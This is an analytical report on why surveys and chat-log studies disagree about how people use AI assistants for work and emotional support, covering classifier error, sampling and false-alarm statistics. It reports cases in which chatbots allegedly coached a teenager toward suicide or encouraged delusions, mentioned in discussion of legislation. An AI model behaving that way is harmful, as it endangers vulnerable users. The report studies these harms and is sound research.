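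Across all 332 activities, the correlation between the survey and the logs was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.10 for Copilot and 0.34 for Claude. These figures are low partly because a standard correlation gives the most weight to a few very large shares. When Bick and colleagues compared only the activities' rankings, the correlations rose to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.57. The survey and the logs therefore match moderately on which activities are more common, but not on each one's share of the total.

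The logs also differ from one another. The standard correlation between Claude and Copilot was only 0.08, so Claude's figures were closer to the survey's than to Copilot's. Some of these differences are probably real, since Claude attracts programmers, but others seem to come from labelling. OpenAI's 2025 study put programming at 4.2% of messages, but only 0.5% of ChatGPT use is classified as designing computer systems, so most requests about code must have been classified as other activities.

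The data also cover different periods. The Claude figures come from a March 2025 release and the Copilot conversations from 2024, before the survey first asked about tasks.

Bick and colleagues mainly blame the way classifiers assign chats to tasks. Without information about the user's occupation, a classifier tends to assign chats to basic activities, such as editing or gathering information, which become catch-all categories. The ten largest activities make up 46% to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

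The survey's design also widens the gap, because respondents saw only the activities that O*NET lists for their own occupation. A lawyer who edits contracts with ChatGPT would have to report this under something like drafting legal documents, since O*NET doesn't list editing separately for most jobs. Even if every respondent who was offered editing had used AI for it, editing's share would have stayed below half a per cent. We therefore can't use the 0.1% to estimate how much editing people do with AI, or the 15.1% to estimate how much of that editing was part of a larger task.

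### Could heavy users or missing accounts explain it?

Even with perfect labels, a survey of workers and a count of messages would give different shares. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task t as

Cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ

where ωₜ is the task's share of all work, aₜ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and nₜ is the number of chats each use takes. The survey measures the first two. If nₜ is higher for editing than for planning, editing will have a larger share in the logs.

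The number of messages per use, nₜ, varies a lot. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. But this variation can't explain the gap for editing. To turn 0.1% of uses into 15.1% of messages, each use of AI for editing would have to take well over 100 times as many messages as the average for everything else. Counting conversations instead of messages doesn't remove the disagreement either, because Copilot's figures count conversations and match the survey no better than ChatGPT's do.

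Missing business accounts can't explain the editing gap either. The ChatGPT and Claude figures leave out accounts that employers provide, while the survey covers any generative AI a worker knowingly uses. To lower editing's share from 15.1% to 0.1%, the missing accounts would need at least 100 times as much use as the accounts in the data, with almost no editing.

Business accounts could explain more of the gap for directing operations. If they had as much use as the other accounts, about 8% of business use would have to be for directing operations to bring ChatGPT's overall share up to the survey's 4.1%. That is possible, though a classifier would be no better at recognising such work in a business account. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released data on business use, which researchers could use to repeat the comparison.

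Another approach is to correct for who uses each product. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), Yin and Ogut compare the mix of occupations on AI platforms with that of the US workforce and reweight some of the measures. This can help if a platform has a larger share of programmers than the workforce does. But when occupations are inferred from chat text, any mistakes in matching chats to occupations also affect the weights.

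### Missing context, classifier error and survey error

Suppose a warehouse manager asks ChatGPT to shorten a memo about next month's shifts. The label "Edit written materials" describes the request correctly but leaves out its purpose, which is to run the warehouse. If the prompt contains only the memo, the classifier lacks context, and even a careful human reader might not know whether the sender is the manager or an assistant. If the prompt begins "I manage a warehouse" and the classifier still picks editing, we might call that an error.

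An earlier round of the same survey provides the best evidence that the task list matters. That round covered basic activities instead of O*NET tasks, and writing came first, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 study. So at least some of the disagreement goes away when the survey covers the kinds of activities a classifier can identify from a chat.

Bick and colleagues also point out that a handful of generic activities account for nearly all of the excess in the logs, while the shortfall is spread over many activities. We'd expect this if chats about many kinds of work ended up in a few catch-all categories. But we'd see much the same pattern if people really used AI mostly for editing and looking things up, so it doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

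Merging categories tests whether a classifier confuses similar activities, because those mistakes disappear once both activities are in the same group. With 37 groups instead of 332, the correlation with the survey rose from 0.11 to 0.54 for ChatGPT and from 0.34 to 0.54 for Claude, but only from 0.10 to 0.21 for Copilot. Confusion between similar activities is therefore probably part of the problem. Merging further, to 9 groups, hardly changed the figures, though one large group can strongly affect a correlation based on so few.

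Better classifiers may not fix the rest. In Microsoft's tests, people who read the same conversations agreed only moderately on which O*NET activities matched them. Some of that disagreement may come from overlap between those activities, and some from prompts with too little information.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) used a list of activities made for scientists to classify over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 people on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. AI use can therefore be heavily weighted towards basic activities even when the users' profession is known, although a short list also makes it more likely that each activity has a large share.

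Scientists on Claude seem to have different habits. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. Even for scientists alone, the two companies' figures aren't comparable, because their users, products and categories differ.

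The survey could also be wrong. Its rankings of activities by AI use were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 between rounds, so the answers aren't just noise. But respondents could make the same mistake in every round. For example, the activity "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures" is so broad that a manager who uses AI for anything at work might tick it.

Some of the results for occupations are surprising enough to raise doubts. In the survey, 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with about 20% predicted from their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers in such occupations have more freedom to try AI. Chance and careless answers are also plausible explanations. Some occupations in the comparison had as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error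 would be about 21 points, and the biggest surprises in a long list will include some flukes. The researchers did remove suspected bots and people who answered too fast.

We can therefore rule out message counts and missing accounts as the main reason for the largest gap between the survey and the ChatGPT logs. We can't separate the effects of missing context, classifier error and survey error, because all three would make generic activities look more common in the logs than in the survey. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that they also can't measure how much other differences contribute, such as who uses each platform. To measure these effects, researchers need survey answers and chat logs from the same people.

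### Answers and logs from the same people

Anthropic has begun to collect both survey answers and chat logs. On 22 April 2026, it launched a monthly survey in which its AI interviewer asks Claude users about their work, what has changed and what they expect (Anthropic, 2026). Each month, Anthropic invites a small random sample of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old.

Anthropic linked the first survey answers to the same people's use of Claude from mid-May to early June, so that researchers could compare opinions with behaviour. It drew up to 20 sessions at random for each person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. Those who more often handed whole tasks to Claude said that AI could do a larger share of their work, and were more optimistic about their pay and job security. The comparison can't show whether delegating made people more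 optimistic or optimism led them to delegate more.

The survey and chat logs also disagree about management. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than management. Some of their sessions may also have been management that looked like writing, as with the warehouse memo. Or managers may be keener to answer surveys, or have fewer sessions than programmers. Checking how the classifier labelled the managers' own sessions would help show which explanation is right.

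Anthropic's survey asked respondents what share of their tasks AI *could* do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than the share Anthropic sees in its logs, and its report concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". The question can't support that conclusion, because someone may believe that AI could write all their reports and still write every one themselves.

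A better test would be to ask Bick and colleagues' questions of people whose sessions Anthropic can analyse, and then have the classifier label each session twice, once with the person's occupation and once without. If adding the occupation changed the label on the warehouse manager's chats from editing to directing operations, missing context would be the likely cause of the disagreement. The researchers would have to check that the classifier didn't also label unrelated chats as management, such as a manager's request for a recipe. They could also ask people what a particular session was for, and count a wrong label as a classifier error if the purpose was clear from the text.

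Survey error would be the hardest cause of disagreement to prove. If someone says they use AI for budgets and none of their sampled sessions is about a budget, the sample may simply have missed it. A use that makes up 5% of a person's sessions has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 random ones, and a 77% chance of not appearing in five. Analysing every session would fix this, but it would still miss what people do in other products. If a manager plans shifts with Copilot at the office and uses Claude only at home, saying that they use AI to plan shifts would seem false when checked against their Claude sessions.

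The people in the linked sample also differ from other workers. About 30% have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. Linking their answers to their chats could therefore show how far to trust each method for regular Claude users, but not for workers in general.

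## Why estimates of emotional use range so widely

Estimates from surveys and logs differ even more for emotional use than for work. In 2025, Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional. The ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and UNU cites a further 0.4% from that study for games and roleplay. But *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, and 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at some point in the previous 12 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also puts the share at about a third. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, reported in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion.

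| Source | What it counts | Whom it covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations that involve interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay | Adults on Claude's Free and Pro plans | 6–18 April 2025 | 2.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | Adults on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans | May 2024 to June 2025 | 1.9% |
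| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages for games and roleplay | Same | Same | 0.4% |
| Pew | People who have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | US adults | Ever, as of February 2026 | 10% |
| British survey | People who have used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support | UK adults | Past year | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | People who have used an AI companion | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Ever, as of 2025 | 72% |

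OpenAI's Signals series now runs to September 2026, but it doesn't update the 1.9% or the 0.4%. It groups both with greetings and small talk under "self-expression", so a rise in that topic could mean that more people confide in ChatGPT or just that more of them greet it. The true shares may well have changed. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, mental health topics rose by 19% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and more donors came to treat ChatGPT as a companion.

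### From conversations to people

The British figure is more than 11 times Anthropic's, but it counts people, while Anthropic's counts conversations. Anthropic didn't analyse its data by user, so we have to guess how many people had emotional conversations. Suppose Claude's users average five conversations a week. Every 100 users then have 500 conversations a week, of which 14 or 15 are emotional. If each came from a different person, 14.5% of users had an emotional conversation that week. If the people who had emotional conversations averaged two each, the share is about 7%.

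Anthropic reports that its sample contains an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category, and concludes that a few heavy users aren't driving the results. The figure can't show this, because a random sample includes only some of each person's conversations, and even a heavy user will usually appear just once. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100, and everyone in the emotional data had 20 such conversations during those 13 days, the average would still be about 1.1.

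Use of companion apps can vary greatly from person to person. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten people's conversations with an AI companion over up to 120 days. Two of the ten account for 73% of the 27,218 messages, so any percentage calculated from all the messages would mostly describe those two people.

News reports sometimes confuse shares of messages with shares of people. Gizmodo wrote that 0.4% of people talked to ChatGPT about relationships and personal reflections, but 0.4% is the share of messages that involved games and roleplay.

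### A week or a year

The estimate depends heavily on the period measured. In the British survey, 33% of adults had used AI for these purposes in the past year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

We can't convert a weekly log figure into a yearly one by multiplying it by 33/8, because each week's logs include some people who do this only occasionally. The survey implies that 25% of adults did it less than weekly. If they did it six times a year on average, about 3% of adults would be occasional users who appear in a given week's logs. Adding the 8% who did it at least weekly gives 11%, so the yearly figure of 33% would be three times the weekly one.

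If the same ratio holds for Claude, 7% of users in a week would become about 22% in a year. Changing the unit and the period would then multiply Anthropic's 2.9% by about 7.5, closing most of the gap to 33%. But the definition and the population also differ, and adjusting for them lowers the estimate again.

### Advice, health and comfort

Most of the conversations in Anthropic's 2.9% are about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together make up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Someone who asked Claude how to apologise to a sister might not tell a pollster that this was "emotional support". The 22% assumes that everyone in Anthropic's emotional data would report their use in the British survey. If only half of them would, it falls to 11%.

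Anthropic's definition also excludes content creation (such as writing stories), roleplay in which the user sent fewer than four messages, and requests for medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis. To check how much this mattered, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those that were, 86% already fell into one of its emotional categories. Including the other 14% would raise the estimate from 2.9% to at most 3.4%. But the sample contained no content creation, and Claude judged both the categories and the emotional significance. If Claude tends to overlook distress that people don't state openly, the check would miss it too.

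The way OpenAI's categories separate similar messages matters more for estimates of emotional use. OpenAI's classifier instructions list "Im feeling worried" as an example of personal reflection, but they put a request for tips on reducing stress under health. A question about what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary also counts as personal reflection, while "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as games and roleplay. The 1.9% of messages counted as personal reflection can therefore include anniversary planning and exclude requests for an AI partner.

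A broader definition gives a higher figure. In another Anthropic study, of one million conversations, about 6% asked for personal advice, according to the University of Michigan. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers and 12% relationships. Relationship advice made up about 0.7% of all conversations, and much of the 6% would not count as emotional under a narrower definition. In the Rutgers data, emotional support makes up about 4.4% of conversations. The log estimates range from about 2% to 6%, and differences in definition probably explain much of that range.

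Whether a health question counts as emotional support should depend on what the person wants, not on the topic. Someone who asks which painkiller is safe to take with wine wants a fact, while someone who writes that they are frightened about tomorrow's biopsy probably wants comfort, even if they also ask how long it takes. A single topic label puts both under health. Anthropic lets its classifier choose several labels, so it can record the fear as well as the medical question.

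Giving a conversation several labels also helps when it changes direction. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often emerges from conversations that began as ordinary tasks, and calls it a common by-product of everyday AI use. Anthropic noticed that long coaching and counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. If conversations often shift like this, people may remember receiving support from ones that a classifier labelled as work. The paper cites a survey in which about 25% of US users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that put such support at about 3% of interactions. Those figures show that many people have done this at least once and that few conversations involve it, but they don't show how the conversations began.

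### Users, non-users and what remains

Anthropic's data covers people who use Claude, while the British survey also includes adults who don't use AI. If about half of adults use AI, as Pew found for chatbots in the United States, then 11% to 22% of users is about 5% to 11% of adults.

| Change | Running estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (share of conversations) | 2.9% | Anthropic's count |
| Unit: share of users in a week | 7% | Assumes five conversations per user, and two emotional ones for each person who has any |
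| Period: share of users in a year | 22% | Assumes the yearly figure is three times the weekly one, as estimated from the British survey |
| Definition: use that people would report as emotional | 11–22% | Assumes that between half and all of the people would report it |
| Population: share of all adults | 5–11% | Assumes that half of adults use AI |

The last line is close to Pew's 10% but well below the British 33%. The result depends heavily on the guess of five conversations a week. A guess of ten would raise it to between 11% and 22%. The unexplained gap between Anthropic's logs and the British survey is therefore a factor of 1.5 to 6, and only Anthropic has the data to narrow it down.

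Differences between products may explain some of the remaining variation, since people who want company may choose something other than Claude. But companion apps are unlikely to be the main reason. In the British survey, far more people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68%) than AI designed for companionship (5%). And emotional use doesn't seem much more common on ChatGPT than on Claude, at least by OpenAI's narrower definition.

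The British sample may also include too many people who are keen on AI. The respondents had joined an experiment about relationships with AI, and the researchers surveyed them before it began. The sample matched the census, which doesn't cover interest in chatbots. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from AI, so having too many of them in the sample could raise the result a lot. Suppose 55% of heavy users and 5% of everyone else do this. If heavy users make up 10% of the population but 30% of the sample, the survey will find 20% when the true figure is 10%.

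The wording of the question probably matters too. "Social interaction" could include wishing ChatGPT good morning, which few people would call emotional support. Surveys in the United States also vary. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites two nationally representative surveys, in which 16% of adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. Pew's figures are 4% for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. All four figures are shares of adults, so they don't differ because of the unit measured. Someone who asked a chatbot about the symptoms of ADHD might say yes to a question about mental health and no to one about emotional support.

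### What the teen survey meant by "companion"

Common Sense Media's 72% is the highest figure in the first table, but it measures use of a type of product, not the reasons for using it. Common Sense Media described AI companions to teenagers as digital friends or characters designed for conversations that feel personal, such as Character.AI and Replika. It told them it wasn't asking about homework helpers or voice assistants that only answer questions. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could still count if a teenager used it for personal conversation, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether their use qualified.

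The 72% also includes anyone who had tried a companion once. About 52% were regular users, meaning they used one at least a few times a month. Gizmodo reports that about one in three teenagers in the same survey used AI for social interaction and relationships. Asking what teenagers used AI for, rather than which product they used, therefore cuts the figure by more than half, even without shortening the time period.

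*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes the 52% as teenagers who regularly use AI "for companionship", but only a third of the young companion-app users in Sensor Tower's survey said companionship was what they wanted. The paper also cites another survey of American teenagers, in which only 13% had used generative AI for emotional support.

It also cites a survey in which 42% of teenagers said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. The share who had one themselves could be much lower. If each teenager knows about the habits of 20 others, and companions are spread evenly, a rate of 2.6% would produce the 42%.

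Many adults who try an AI companion don't keep using it. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had used one, such as Replika or Character.AI. Of these, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, and 44% did so at least weekly, which is about 9% of the whole sample. Even that 9% is hard to reconcile with the earlier British survey, in which only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. Growth between the two surveys may explain part of the difference. Some respondents may also have counted ChatGPT as an AI companion, because the term is vague.

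Which chatbot people use only partly indicates what they use it for, even among devoted users. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who all spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 such users. Some confided in ChatGPT, and some had Replika help with their writing. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for fans of each chatbot, so their results can't show how common these uses are.

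### Logs, a survey and a trial together

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined three kinds of evidence. The researchers ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence. They surveyed more than 4,000 users through a pop-up and linked the answers to chat logs. They also ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days.

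Most conversations in the logs contained no emotional cues, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of those that did. This is much better evidence of uneven use than Anthropic's average of 1.15 conversations per user, because the researchers could compare users with one another. This concentration also means that a smaller share of users had any emotional conversations than if the same conversations had been spread evenly.

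In both the platform data and the trial, people who used ChatGPT the most reported more signs of emotional dependence on it. This doesn't prove that heavy use makes people dependent. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, but participants decided how long to chat beyond a daily minimum. People who were already lonely or inclined to become attached may have chosen to chat longer.

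The trial's random assignment allows a fair comparison of text with voice, but the results were mixed and depended on how people felt at the start and how much they used ChatGPT. The trial can't show how common emotional use is, since the researchers told some participants to have personal conversations. Anthropic cites the research as agreeing with its own finding that emotional use is rare, but notes that OpenAI found emotional topics more common in voice conversations. Anthropic's study covered only text, so its estimate of 2.9% may be too low for products that people often speak to.

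### Signs of suicidal planning

Some of the most serious uses are too rare to show up in ordinary usage figures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Bauschard calculates in *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US* that this would be about 1.05 million people if ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

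OpenAI also reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The share of users is seven times the share of messages because most of what these people write shows no such signs. If 700 million users send 18 billion messages a week, they average about 26 each, and affected users would average three or four messages with such signs. Since OpenAI rounded the 0.01%, the true average could be anywhere from two to six.

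The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week, though both extremes are unrealistic.

### When most alarms are false

OpenAI warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. One reason is that false alarms can outnumber real cases, as in the earlier example of harmful legal advice. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the true rate of suicidal planning is 0.15%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99.5%. Among a million users, the results would be:

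| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Other users | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| All users | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

The measured rate is 0.63%, more than four times the true rate, and 79% of the flagged users show no signs of suicidal planning.

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, a simple formula corrects the measured rate:

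true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.0015, which is the original 0.15%.

OpenAI's 0.15% is an estimate, and the numbers in the table are invented. If the 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, because at 99.5% false alarms alone would produce about 0.5%. Even above 99.85%, small differences in specificity change the result considerably. With a sensitivity of 90%, a measured rate of 0.15% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.06% if the specificity were 99.9%, and about 0.16% if it were 99.99%. If OpenAI has already corrected its estimate for errors, applying the formula again would make it less accurate.

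Such high specificity is harder to reach for users than for messages, because one false alarm flags a person for the week. With 26 messages per user, wrongly flagging one harmless message in 26,000 would wrongly flag about one user in 1,000, or two-thirds of the 0.15%.

To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 harmless conversations, researchers would have to test it on about 30,000 of them without a single false alarm. Chatterji and colleagues tested their topic classifiers on 149 conversations. At a rate of 1.9%, about three of those would be about relationships and personal reflection. At a rate of 0.15%, signs of suicidal planning would most likely not appear in a test of that size, so it couldn't measure how often a classifier catches them either.

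The same problem could affect Anthropic's 2.9%, though less severely. Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters on 100 conversations, and the labels agreed on the type of emotional conversation 84.3% of the time. This doesn't show how many of the disagreements were false alarms or missed cases, so we can't use it to correct the 2.9%. If Claude caught 90% of emotional conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the true share would be about 2.1%. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the others, the true share would be only about 1%.

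Careless survey answers have a similar effect. If 2% of the people who never use AI for emotional reasons ticked "daily" by mistake, they would account for about a third of the British survey's 4% daily users but would hardly affect the 33% figure.

A company can also estimate the error by having clinicians review a random sample of flagged conversations, if its privacy rules allow this. In the example with a million users, clinicians who reviewed 200 flagged users would find about 43 real cases. Multiplying the measured 0.63% by 43/200 gives about 0.14%, close to the true rate. The remaining difference comes from the 150 people the classifier missed. Clinicians reviewing unflagged users at random would have to check more than 6,000, on average, to find one of them.

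## How usage figures shape safety work and policy

AI companies use chat logs to find misuse and to decide which risks need attention. Companies and politicians also cite usage figures in public arguments, and their descriptions of the figures can be very different from what the researchers counted.

### Finding misuse in the logs

Anthropic's safety team uses Clio without some of the privacy protections that apply to research. Safety runs have no minimum cluster size and no final check for private details. A few authorised staff can also trace a cluster back to the accounts in it, which they need to do in order to ban anyone.

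Clusters are especially useful for finding abuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. They also found automated accounts that sent near-identical requests for sexual roleplay, and others that resold access to Claude. Staff investigate accounts before banning them because a cluster can include innocent users.

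Anthropic also uses Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the clusters where the two measures differed pointed to likely mistakes. The classifiers had often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, as well as job applications, possibly because CVs contain many personal details. They had also missed a good deal of sexual content.

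This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a poor way to find a single case of extreme misuse. Removing the minimum cluster size doesn't fix that, because the algorithm still groups an unusual conversation with others that merely resemble it.

### Which risks come first

In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, Nicholas (2024) argues that policymakers need data on how people use AI. In support, he cites the definition used by NIST, the US standards agency, in which risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences.

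A share of messages is at best a rough guide to how likely a harm is, and it doesn't measure how severe the harm would be. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, which would put them near the bottom of any list of topics. But it also found them among 0.07% of weekly users, which would be about 490,000 people if ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The figure doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT harmed, but it is large enough to justify investigating.

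Anecdotes have the opposite bias. The table uses three invented problems on one service over a year, with harm measured in days of healthy life lost.

| Problem | Messages | Public posts | People affected | Average days lost | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in schoolwork | 100,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Bad advice about medicines | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Encouragement of delusions | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

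Schoolwork errors come first by number of messages, and delusions come first by number of posts. Bad advice about medicines does the most total harm but tops neither ranking. People who felt ill for a week after taking the wrong dose may have no dramatic story to tell and may never connect the illness with the chatbot.

To fill in the last three columns with real data, a company would have to count people instead of messages and correct for false alarms. It would also have to find out what happened after the chat, from follow-up surveys, medical records or trials, and estimate how many people would have suffered the same harm without AI, since bad advice about medicines is also easy to find on forums.

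The people affected by an assistant's use aren't always its users. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with an assistant is one user but may have thousands of victims. The fraud may not be apparent from the logs, because, as Nicholas points out, a request for an email about an unpaid bill could come from a scammer or from someone who is owed money.

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about how to rank harms, because someone has to decide how many hours of wasted schoolwork are as bad as a week of illness. Some of the most severe harms also haven't happened yet. If nobody has used an assistant to carry out a major attack, the logs will contain no cases of it, even though the risk remains. Before releasing a model, companies therefore also need to test what it could help people do.

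### From "have used" to "a substitute for friendship"

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), Common Sense Media's survey of American teenagers, reported that 72% "have used AI companions at least once". Within a day, the organisation's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025), repeated that wording but also quoted its head, James Steyer, describing "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". The 72% figure doesn't show this, because it includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once. In the same survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% spent less.

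On the same day, Common Sense Media (2025) put out a statement on AB 1064, a California bill it sponsored that would ban AI companions for minors. The statement changed "have used" to "are using". Three months later, senators introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would also ban AI companions for minors. Two of the senators gave similar percentages, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

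| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Robb and Mann | 72% of teens "have used AI companions at least once" |
| 16 July 2025 | Common Sense Media, on AB 1064 | "3 in 4 teens are using social AI companions" |
| 28 October 2025 | Senator Hawley | Over 70% of American children "are now using these AI products" |
| 28 October 2025 | Senator Murphy | Nearly 70% of teenagers "are turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship" |

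Neither senator named a source, so we can't be sure they had this survey in mind. Before it came out, Common Sense Media had already said that "7 in 10 teens" were using AI, which is a much broader claim.

Hawley's figure is too high whether he meant companions or chatbots in general. The survey found that 52% of teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, but it didn't include younger children. His figure is closer to the one for chatbots in general. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a survey five months later, found that 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot at some point.

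The survey doesn't support Murphy's claim. Only 9% of teenagers said they used an AI companion as a friend or best friend. The closest finding to substitution was that a third of companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers, had at least once discussed something important with an AI instead of a person. Murphy also said that chatbots were making teenagers more isolated, but a single survey can't show this, since teenagers who are already isolated may be more likely to use chatbots.

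Even the 72% may be too high. Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, reports that Michael Robb, who leads Common Sense Media's research, wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary use of ChatGPT. The survey's definition would have allowed them to.

The case for the GUARD Act doesn't depend on the 70% figure. Robb and Mann make a better argument, that when so many teenagers use companions, harm to even a small percentage means many victims. But that argument needs an estimate of how many are harmed, which the survey doesn't provide. It found that 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something the AI said or did, which could be anything from a clumsy joke to a serious threat. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes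 Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

### California argued from individual cases

The survey seems to have had little influence on SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill on 3 February 2025, and Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed it that day, but the survey didn't begin until April.

In a letter to other legislators that August, Senator Steve Padilla's office (2025) relied on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. The briefing for the final votes, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), describes several more cases. The press release from Padilla's office announcing the law, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, focuses on Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after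 forming a relationship with a chatbot. None of these three documents cites the 72% figure.

Individual cases are good evidence that a severe harm is possible, and that can be enough to justify a modest safeguard such as a referral to a crisis line. They can't show how common the harm is. In his letter, Padilla tries to show the scale with OpenAI's figure of 9 million weekly users in California, but that figure includes people who use ChatGPT for any purpose, and the age groups he cites are all adults.

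In April 2026, legislators were promoting a stronger bill, SB 1119. *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying that what happened to Raine "is not an edge case; it is a warning". One death can't show whether such cases are rare. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning is better evidence that the problem extends beyond a few families, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT makes matters worse or how often it helps.

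### From wider adoption to a basic right

OpenAI has also drawn a political conclusion from usage figures. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, Chatterji and colleagues found that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. They also found that use was growing fastest in poorer countries.

In *How people are using ChatGPT*, its announcement of the study, OpenAI says that the broader user base "underscores our belief" in access to AI as "a basic right". It also says that gaps in use are closing "as we increasingly democratize AI".

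The figures support the claim that adoption has widened, but faster growth in poor countries doesn't necessarily mean they are catching up with rich ones. OpenAI says growth rates in the poorest countries were more than four times those in the richest. Suppose use rises from 1% to 6% of people in a poor country and from 30% to 60% in a rich one. The poor country's growth rate is five times the rich country's, but the gap between them widens from 29 to 54 percentage points.

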